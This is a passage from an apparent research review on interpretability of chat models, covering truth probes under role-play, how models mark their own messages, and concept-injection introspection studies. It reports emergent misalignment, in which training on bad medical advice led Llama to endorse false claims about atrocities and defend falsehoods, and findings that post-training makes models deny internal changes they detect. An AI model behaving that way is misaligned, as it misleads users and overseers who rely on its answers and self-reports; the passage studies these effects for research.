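After fine-tuning, false claims that the character would have believed scored an average of 0.43 in Llama and 0.36 in Qwen. True claims that the character would have accepted averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen, so they were probably almost as high beforehand, perhaps because claims about the aether resemble real physics.

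The role did have a selective effect, in that falsehoods the character believed lost less of their score than those the character rejected. With the system prompt, this held for all 15 characters in Llama. The effect did not appear with irrelevant facts or with facts mixed from several characters. But for the fine-tuned Llama models, the difference was close to zero when Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe to each tuned model and put its scores on the common scale.

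The models' behaviour also suggests that the change was shallow. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned Llama models maintained 14.2% of the believed falsehoods, but 64.9% of the truths that the character would have accepted.

The small effect of ordinary role-play doesn't seem to be due to an insensitive probe, since the probe detected larger changes in other cases. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama, this raised the probe's score for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. A more intensive form of character training changed probe scores more than role-play but less than emergent misalignment, though its models defended 62% of the character's false beliefs.

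### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in where they read the activations. Lampinen and colleagues scored a "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored the end of a statement in the user's message. This could matter because a model playing Darwin need not treat a visitor's claim as Darwin's. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's turn didn't significantly change their results, so this probably isn't the main difference between the experiments.

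They also measured different things. A margin compares two answers to the same question, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues measured where false claims score between the averages for false and true statements. Both results could hold in one model, as the last row of the invented scores shows, and the scores of all the answers in the consciousness conversation shifted towards "nonfactual". However, Sturgeon and colleagues also tested facts that the character's era had rejected. If the role had reversed the ranking of truths and falsehoods, one would expect the scores of these facts in particular to fall, but prompting and ordinary fine-tuning did not selectively lower them.

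Framing is a more promising explanation, though hiding the pretence is evidently not enough to protect a character's beliefs. A system prompt that assigns a character makes the pretence explicit, like the science-fiction stories that barely affected Gemma. The unnamed biographical facts contain no explicit role, yet they protected the character's beliefs less than the system prompt did.

The topic of the conversation seems to matter most. In Lampinen and colleagues' scripts, the model had already spent several turns taking a position on the topic of the test questions, whereas a system prompt about Darwin's life and manner of speaking need not mention the aether. Gemma's general facts also kept their ranking while it played the same role, which suggests that adopting a role isn't enough to change what a probe reads as true.

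Work on shorter exchanges weakly supports this explanation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and then froze it. When the user asked again without adding any information and the model gave another wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32 on questions it had not been trained on. The rise did not depend on the model changing its wording. Llama-3-8B showed a rise of 0.20, but the effect did not generalize to new questions in four other models.

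Tran also cites Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026), who studied two language models collaborating through dialogue and found that one partner's assertion can shift the other model's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. A probe's score for a claim may therefore depend on whether someone has already asserted it, even when the model isn't playing an elaborate role.

One could test how a conversation changes a probe's readings by having a model play Darwin and defend the existence of the aether for several turns. The probe would then score the claim that the aether exists and another belief of the period that nobody had mentioned.

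### Where the probe reads and how researchers label

A probe can also fail in a conversation for reasons unrelated to roles. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned simple true and false statements into short chats with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. They always read the activation at the last token. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on chats that ended with the statement, but poorly when more conversation followed it.

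Probes transferred considerably better from short chats to longer ones when every chat ended with the same request, which asked the model to judge whether the chat contained truths or lies. A request to count letters helped less but was still better than no request, so part of the benefit came from giving every chat the same ending. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a monitor given a single conversation couldn't do.

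This failure doesn't explain Gemma's reversal. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation over the answer itself, so later messages couldn't obscure it. An overall loss of signal should also have affected the general facts, and it would push a probe towards chance rather than reverse its ranking.

The labels used to train a probe also affect what it reads as true, especially for claims that a model has little information about. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the activations of sixteen models fixed and changed which statements were labelled true in the probe's training data. Some statements were about invented things that no model could have read about, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," and others were about familiar fiction, such as a city in a cartoon. The table shows how many of the probe's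 judgments flipped when it was retrained with one of these groups labelled as true.

| Subject | Unfamiliar inventions labelled true | Familiar fiction labelled true |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Meanings of words | 40.6% | 8.2% |

These flips occurred without any conversation, so they are changes in the probe, not in the model. Still, they suggest why a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is a difficult test. If training leaves the answer unsettled, a probe fitted on basic science has little basis for classifying it as true or false. The activations for familiar fiction were also far from those for factual statements, which is consistent with the weak effect of stories on Gemma. Some of that distance may come from the unusual names, though.

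### Three readings of the reversal

Gemma's best estimate may really have changed in response to the conversation as evidence. Its answers changed along with the margin, and none of its answers about chakras was correct by the end. But an estimate based on accumulating evidence shouldn't reverse each time the other side of a debate speaks. A lasting change of estimate should also affect the model's reasoning on related questions. After emergent-misalignment training, Llama used its false claims in answering 82% of such questions, compared with 34.5% for the fine-tuned characters. Lampinen and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on Gemma.

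They prefer to say that the representations follow the role the model is playing, so that the direction encodes what is true within the role. That explains the swings in the debate, and also the stability of general facts, since a guru who claims to be a god can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. Training on opposite day doesn't rule it out, because that prompt is an instruction to reverse the real answer and doesn't set up a point of view from which the wrong answers are true. The Darwin prompt is harder to reconcile with this view, because the aether should score as true for a model playing him, unless a prompt establishes the role's opinions much less firmly than several turns of argument do.

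The third possibility is that the conversation changed what the direction tracks, from truth to something else, such as agreement with what the assistant has already said. Tran's result with repeated answers fits this. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that truth directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle ones, so a direction fitted without context may be wrong when context is present. The chakras conversation also offers some support, because after the added exchange the margin on general facts shrank while Gemma's accuracy hardly changed.

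The probe kept ranking general facts correctly in both conversations, which is evidence against drift. This evidence is not fully independent, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on general facts in those same conversations. However, the contrast between general and topic questions also appeared at the other layers where they could decode factuality.

The role reading fits Gemma's results best, and the debate makes a changed estimate the least likely of the three readings. But the role and drift readings predict nearly the same scores in these scripts, because the assistant has just been stating the role's opinion. Three experiments together could distinguish the readings.

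The first experiment would train a new probe on the model's activations after many pairs of conversations, using the true answers as labels. In each pair, the assistant would defend the truth in one conversation and a falsehood in the other. Researchers would then test the probe on a topic left out of its training. If the probe ranked the correct answer first even after the assistant had defended the wrong one, the model would still be encoding the correct answer. A failure would be weaker evidence that the model had stopped encoding it, because probes often transfer badly between topics.

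A second experiment would test the original probe on claims that the role clearly implies but nobody has stated. A third would push the activation over a claim towards "false" along the original direction, then ask for advice that depends on the claim, such as whether a follower with an infected cut needs antibiotics. The control would be a push in a random direction with the same side effects.

| Result after the conversation | Estimate changed | True within the role | Probe drifted to "already said" |
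|---|---|---|---|
| The new probe still ranks the correct answer first | No | Yes | Yes |
| The original probe reverses on implied but unstated claims | Possibly | Yes | No |
| The push changes the advice | Yes | Yes | No |

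## How a model marks its own messages

One possible explanation for Gemma's reversal was that the truth probe had drifted towards whatever the assistant had already said. That would require the model to distinguish the assistant's messages from the user's. The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of formatting, labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The label takes up only a few tokens, and it is not obvious whether it changes how the model represents the rest of the message, or whether the model uses that change to tell which messages are its own.

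Researchers use "self-reference" for at least four different abilities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Ability | What would show it | What that evidence can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Using "I" | Correct first-person replies, or a feature active on first-person words | The feature may also be active on a stranger's diary |
| Representing the concept of an AI assistant | A feature active on text about assistants, which changes the model's replies when edited | The model may not apply the concept to itself |
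| Marking a message as its own | Different activations for the same text when the template assigns it to the assistant | The difference may only record formatting |
| Recognising its own writing style | Picking out its own text when nothing labels the author | It may rely on length, or on a style that all chat models share |

A forged message, which a developer writes and puts in the assistant's part of a conversation, shows whether a model identifies its own messages by the template or by style. The model will treat the message as its own if it relies on the template, but not if it relies on style.

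### Features for "I" and for an assistant

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' training text contained no conversations in Claude's own format, but several features were active on a wide range of prompts in that format. In ordinary text, one of these features responded to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant. When the researchers set this feature to minus two times its maximum value and asked "Who are you?", Claude answered "I am a person who is here to help you" instead of describing itself as an AI made by Anthropic.

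The reply still uses "I", so the edit changed what kind of thing the model described itself as, but not its grammar. But this is a single example, and the edit was extreme because it gave these features negative values, which they never take in an unedited run.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that were active when someone asked Claude about itself, for example "What is it like to be you?" They discarded any also active on a question about the weather. The labels of the remaining features included ghosts and souls, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, being trapped, saying "I'm fine" insincerely, and first-person pronouns.

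These labels are weak evidence about Claude, because the texts behind them are mostly about other people and other machines. As the researchers note, a feature for emotions may be active because the model is about to say that it has none. The weather question is also a weak filter, because it doesn't remove what is common to questions about someone's feelings. Asking what it is like to be a nurse would have been a stricter test. The labels that survived included quotation marks and negation, which have little to do with a self.

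### Recognising a style

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, could recognise its own writing. They had the model summarise articles and continue texts. They then gave it pairs of texts, one it had written and one by a person or another model, and asked it to choose its own.

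At first the chat model recognised its own texts surprisingly well, partly because they tended to be longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from people's, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models. So it mostly recognised how chat models write. When it judged one text at a time, it ranked its own above a person's 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The base model performed at chance.

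Another possible cue is how predictable a text is. In 99% of pairs, the model's own continuation was far more predictable to the model than the person's, but its judgments hardly correlated with predictability. Relying on predictability would usually have made those judgments more accurate.

To find a direction behind these judgments, Ackerman and Panickssery took texts that the model had attributed correctly and computed the difference between the mean activations for its own texts and for people's. They then removed components related to the answer words, such as "A", "B", "I" and "he". Steering along the resulting direction at layers 14 to 16 could make the model say that it had or hadn't written nearly any text. When steered this way and shown a news report about election lawsuits, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

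Erasing the direction at layer 16, from the token where the model answers, cut how often the model claimed a text as its own from about 50% to under 30%. The same edit had no effect on unrelated yes-or-no tasks. The model therefore normally uses this direction when it claims a text. But the claims fell regardless of who wrote the text, so the result is more about how the model decides to say "mine" than how it detects style.

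The evidence about detection is weaker. Adding the direction to a text's tokens, but not to the answer token, made the model more likely to say it had written the text. However, erasing the direction from the text's tokens lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that scored highest along the direction were cheerful and conversational, and the lowest were unpleasant or technical, so "sounds like a helpful assistant" would describe the direction about as well as "self".

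### The Assistant as a yardstick

Later work used the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is much better at the task. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that this model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 on its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero on summaries written by people. It also labeled summaries by its base version as its own, though it had not written them in any ordinary sense, only could have.

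G. then had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and judge whether it had written them, as each character and as the default Assistant. As the Assistant, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 on the librarian's summaries and 0.05 on the pirate's. The judgments weren't symmetrical. As the pirate, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 on the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 on the pirate's.

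Part of this pattern follows from entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The Assistant tended to disown a character's text when it was much less certain of that text than the character was (a correlation of −0.81). For characters unlike the Assistant, the corresponding comparison with the writer failed. A better predictor was

entropy of the Assistant on the text − entropy of the judging character on the text

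When the model plays a pirate, it tends to claim text as its own if it predicts that text more confidently as a pirate than as the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant as the reference in this formula. The Assistant ranked among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

G. suggests that the model in effect compares how likely the character and the Assistant are to be the author, but calls this speculative. It also can't fully explain the result, because the model reads famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, with very low entropy and still doesn't mark them as its own.

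Steering along an entropy direction throughout the prompt made the model claim to have written nearly every text or almost none. Steering only the tokens before a summary made it more likely to claim human summaries as its own (from 0.16 to 0.71), while steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made it deny writing its own summaries. Steering therefore seems to change the model's prior about authorship before it processes the text. G. spent considerable time looking for the underlying mechanism but did not identify it.

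In these tests the candidate text sat inside a user's message. G. and Lindsey (2026) also varied the format in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other chat models had written to 20 prompts, presenting them as assistant messages, as user messages and with no template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and lower in assistant messages than in the other two formats. When the text was presented as an assistant message, each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own text. The base model showed no such preference, and format had only a modest effect on its entropy.

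Checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B suggest that this develops in stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident on its own text only when that text appeared in assistant messages. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, extended the effect to the other formats.

This implicit recognition, as G. and Lindsey call it, may not require any notion of authorship. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and G. and Lindsey show that even a base model's predictions become more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens. Their results still show that role and authorship affect a model separately, so an experiment on role has to keep the words the same.

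### The same text in three roles

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether a model treats a message as its own because the template assigns it that message. They used 150 short descriptions, of a ledger page for example, that contain no "I" or "you". They put each text in an assistant, a user and a system message, using each model's own template, and followed it with the same question or request. None of the models had written the texts, so they could not use style to recognize a text as their own.

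They describe the activation over a token of the message as

h = c + 1[own]·u + ε

Here c is the part that comes from the text and the model's ongoing computation, 1[own] is 1 for an assistant message and 0 otherwise, the vector u is the self-index, and ε is everything else.

If a later layer reads activations along a direction w, the same token in the assistant's and the user's version gives readings that differ by

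w·u + w·(ε_assistant − ε_user)

The text's contribution c cancels, so unless the errors differ systematically between roles, a readout can detect ownership only if w·u is not zero. A nonzero w·u doesn't guarantee detection, because c also varies along w from one text to the next, and that variation may be much larger than the contribution of u.

In an invented example, c = (2, 1), u = (0, 3), and the system message has an error of (0, 1).

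| Role | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0, 1) | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| User | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| System | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A readout along (0, 1) can distinguish whose message it is, but one along (1, 0) can't, because its w·u = 0. The last column is the measure that Li and colleagues use to find the index in real models. For each role, it divides the distance between the other two roles by the role's average distance from them, so a small value means that the role is far from the other two compared with how far they are from each other. For the assistant here, it is 1 / ((3 + 2) / 2) = 0.4.

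A layer carries the index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three for at least 80% of 75 test texts, measured either over the message or at the end of the prompt. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the model's layers carries the index. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 have a self-index.

The mark also affected predictions when nobody asked about authorship. Li and colleagues measured how much each model's next-token predictions changed when a text moved between the assistant and another role, and divided this by the change when it moved between user and system. The median ratio was 5.1 in models that could also recognise their messages, 1.3 in those with only the index and 0.46 in the rest. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference in activations between an assistant and an external message stayed at full strength to the last third of the text, by which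 point the difference between a user and a system message had halved.

The ratio of 0.46 means that, in those twelve models, moving a text from user to system changed predictions more than moving it to the assistant did. These models have no self-index, a mark that sets the assistant apart from both the user and the system, but their predictions still depend on role, and a probe could probably read the role from their activations.

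### Who wrote this message?

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the AI assistant, the user or the system had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" for assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for user or system messages. Seven models passed, all of which had a self-index. Six other models had one but failed.

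If the index and recognition were unrelated, all seven would fall among the 13 with probability

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two are from the Qwen3.8 family. The models counted as recognising their messages also did so at very different rates. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of assistant messages and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B only 17%. However, the pattern also held in 17 models tested in a more natural order, where the message answered a user's request. Five of them recognised their messages, and again none did so without the index.

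### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether models use the index, Li and colleagues found the eight directions in each layer along which assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. To remove the index from an assistant message, they replaced its values along these directions with the values the same text had as a user message. To add the index to a user message, they did the reverse. They edited every layer at the tokens of the message, the template tokens after it, and the question, but never at the label that starts the message.

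The table shows how often each model answered "you" without edits, and how much of the gap between the two rates each edit closed.

| Model | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user messages | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
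| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal is convincing because it left the label "assistant" in place. The models could still attend to that word, yet they stopped identifying the message as their own. They must therefore determine ownership from later activations, and edits to separate groups of tokens in the Qwen and gpt-oss models suggest that they rely mainly on those at the end of the message. Removal also used values that the model produces by itself, which avoids the problem with oversized pushes.

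Random directions are a weak control here, because eight random directions among thousands contain very little of the difference between two roles. Swapping the values of user and system messages is a better control, and in the Qwen and gpt-oss models it raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points. The edits didn't damage the models in general, since the models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time.

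### The secret game

A direction that mattered only when the model was asked "Who wrote this?" would be of limited interest, so Li and colleagues devised a game in which the right reply depends on who wrote a message, but nobody asks about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. A message might read, for instance, "I'll be the setter. I've picked my number." The model should reply "Go ahead" if this is an assistant message, because the model is then the setter, and should guess a number if it is a user message.

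They ran the game with two system prompts. The second adds a sentence about answering questions that aren't moves. They edited only models that passed a check fixed in advance. EXAONE and MiMo failed because they acted as the setter almost regardless of whose message it was. The others took the right role every time in eight trial games. The table shows how much each edit changed how often the models acted as the setter, in percentage points.

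| Model | Removal, first prompt | Removal, second prompt | Installation, first prompt | Installation, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Failed the check | −100 | Failed the check | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits moved the role in the predicted direction and none moved it the other way, while random directions changed it by at most two points. This is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b uses one mark for two purposes. The results for Qwen3.8-27B are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, removing the mark eliminated the model's claims of authorship but never changed its role in the game, so the model must have been able to infer its role from something else, perhaps the label. With reasoning, adding one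 sentence to the prompt reduced the effect of removing the mark from 41 points to 4.

The same edits could test the drift interpretation of the chakras conversation. Researchers would give the assistant's false claims the index values of user messages, then check whether the truth probe's margin recovered.

### Is it only a record of formatting?

Many templates distinguish assistant messages by more than the role name. Some, for example, insert an empty reasoning block before the text. All seven models that recognised their own messages in the main experiment have templates that add something like this, as do 11 of the 13 models with a self-index. At least seven of the twelve models without a self-index have templates that add nothing.

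DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is consistent with the suspicion. Its template adds a token after the assistant's text, so that token can affect only later tokens. The model carries the index at the end of the prompt, but not at any layer over the assistant's text.

Li and colleagues tested this by dropping the empty reasoning block from Qwen3.8-27B's assistant messages. Without reasoning, the share of its messages that the model claimed fell from 79% to 10%, and the index survived only in early layers, so most of the effect in that mode depends on the block. With reasoning, the model still claimed 63%. Li and colleagues also stopped later tokens in the gpt-oss models from attending to the added formatting. The share claimed fell from 77% to 61% in the 20B model and from 97% to 94% in the 120B model, and replacing the index values still removed the claims.

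The extra tokens also shift the positions of later tokens, but correcting for this changed nothing in Qwen3.8-27B. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the index even though their templates add no formatting, but neither model recognises its own messages. Gemma-4-31B's template also adds none, and that model does recognise its own messages in the natural order.

Li and colleagues also argue that installation works on user messages, which lack this formatting. This argument is less persuasive because they copied the installed values from assistant messages that had the formatting. If the index were a trace of the reasoning block, installation would copy that trace into the user messages.

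The controls show that the index doesn't always reflect extra formatting, though in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning it largely does. They also weaken Li and colleagues' conjecture that training models to act as agents produces the index. Qwen3.8-27B has the index, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not. But the older models' templates add no reasoning block, so a difference in formatting could explain at least part of the contrast.

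In one sense the mark must come from formatting, since the three versions of a message differ only in that. The more important question is whether the model turns these tokens into a more general representation of "mine". Putting the empty reasoning block in a user message would show whether the block is enough to make the model claim the message as its own. A harder test would put several unlabelled notes in one user message, along with a plain statement of which ones the assistant wrote. If the index values appeared over those notes, and removing these values changed the answer, the mark would not depend on the template.

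## Whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states

A model that can tell which messages are its own may still be unable to say what produced them. Chat models describe their own processing when asked, but their training text contains many such descriptions, so a fluent answer proves little. The answer is evidence about the model's internal state only if a different state would have produced different words.

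Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore call a self-report introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also requires accuracy and a causal link, which he calls grounding. A model trained to say that it is a transformer is accurate but fails the grounding test, because it would say so without examining anything. Lindsey also requires that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output, and that it represent the state as a state rather than just turn it into words. A model may fail this last condition if researchers steer it towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about. After writing "I am thinking about", it may say "love" only because steering has made that the most likely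 next word.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, which Anthropic published in October 2025, is to put a known state into a model and see whether the model reports it. He first obtains a direction for a concept such as bread. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the average activation for other words:

bread direction = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

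In a new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Lindsey adds a multiple of the bread direction to the activations at one layer, from just before that question until the end of the reply. The prompt is the same with and without the injection.

A trial counts as a success if the model says it detects an injected thought, says so before using the word, names the right concept and stays coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey chose the best setting after trying different layers and injection strengths, so 20% may be slightly too high.

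The model often failed to report weak injections. Strong ones could take over the reply, as when an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied any injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. To check whether injections just make a model say yes, Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise.

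In another experiment, he forced the model to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the bread direction before the forced reply, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the direction during the later question instead had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activations before the reply, which is evidence of grounding. But it also means that editing those activations can make a model say it intended a word it didn't choose.

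Lindsey points out that he used few prompts, that injections never occur in normal use, and that a direction may carry meanings besides the intended one. He has no direct evidence that the model represents the fact that it is in a particular state. He can check whether the model detects an injection and names the right concept, but not the details it adds, such as that an injected thought felt "overly intense".

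### Detecting a change without identifying it

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than reporting an injection, because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in tests of 30 and 50 trials.

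When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should instead resemble the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, correct names come from steering.

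They also replaced the model's "Ok" in the opening exchange with the concept to be injected, such as "Bread". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The word alone never caused a false alarm when nothing was injected. It helped the models name the concept more than detect it, which suggests that naming and detection are separate processes.

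Their controls are less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, models with an injected thought were as likely to say that another model had one as to say that they did. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports. But a detection rate means little unless researchers also report how often the model says yes to absurd questions at the same layer and strength.

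### How an injection becomes a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" and called them gates. The gates are most active when nothing is injected, and become less active when researchers push the model's activations far enough in either direction.

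One ordinary feature couldn't do this by reading the injected direction, because its activity could only rise or only fall as the push grew. Earlier features have to detect the push first. Here is an invented version with two of them:

carrier A = max(0, s), carrier B = max(0, −s), gate = max(0, 3 − A − B)

| Injection strength s | Carrier A | Carrier B | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
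| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Gemma has hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", each with a small effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology, and others to any abrupt change in a text.

When Macar and colleagues restored the gates to their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected runs into uninjected ones made the model falsely report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Restoring the features that most promote "Yes" made no real difference. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection when something switches off its default "No".

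This ability appears during post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, the model could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. It first did so after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

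Post-training also seems to make models deny what they detect, so a denial is weak evidence that a model detected nothing. When Macar and colleagues erased the direction associated with refusals, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found similar suppression by applying a model's final readout to its middle layers. When models answered "no" despite an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

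### Locating a change

Asking a model which part of a text was altered avoids the bias towards yes and the need to judge free-form replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. When random directions of the same size were injected instead, accuracy was below chance. These figures come from concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported a position in 37% of runs with no injection.

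A set of 32 attention heads, which Zou and colleagues call gates, influenced whether a model reported any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one token with router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the token from the router injection 38% to 40% of the time and the token from the gate injection 3% to 5% of the time.

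Macar and colleagues found that individual attention heads contributed little and that MLPs contributed most. But the tasks differ in where the information enters. In Lindsey's setup, the injection also covers the tokens where the model answers. In Zou and colleagues' task, the information has to reach the answer from an earlier token, and only attention can carry it there.

Some concepts are easier to report than others. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that the direction separating detected concepts from undetected ones correlates with how directly a concept's activation promotes the word for that concept. Zou and colleagues also cite work from July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues on which representations a model can put into words. Its title claims that these representations form a "global workspace", a term from cognitive science for a limited store of information that many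 processes can use. If this is right, a state outside the workspace could affect a model's answers without the model being able to report it, even if the model were honest.

A probe can sometimes recover what a model doesn't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations over one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They compared its answer with a linear probe's prediction from the activation at the position where the model answers.

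| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before the model was trained, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% when the probe was trained on shuffled labels. A strong injection leaves a trace that a probe can detect in almost any network of this design, so training is needed mainly for the model to report the injection. The report is also fragile, since injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 cut the trained model's accuracy to 37.7%.

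This base model could locate a change, whereas Macar and colleagues' base models could not tell whether there was one. The two results may be compatible, because a model can pick the odd sentence out of nine by comparing them with each other, but it needs some standard of what is normal to say whether anything changed at all.

### Edited or merely unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that Lindsey's trials can't distinguish a model that detects edits to its activations from one that detects anything odd. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept.

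| Trial | Activations edited | State unusual | Answer from an edit detector | Answer from an oddity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaslight | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Four open-weight models often classified gaslight trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to oddity in general. They add that even passing this test wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation's length passes a threshold would be causally sensitive to many edits but would have no representation of its own state as such.

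Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count as introspection if the report is grounded, doesn't rely on earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. This dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean. For deciding how far to trust a report, it is more useful to ask which parts of it depend on the model's internal state. The claim "something is unusual" has decent support, but "a researcher edited my activations" does not, and "it is about bread" may be a direct effect of the steering.

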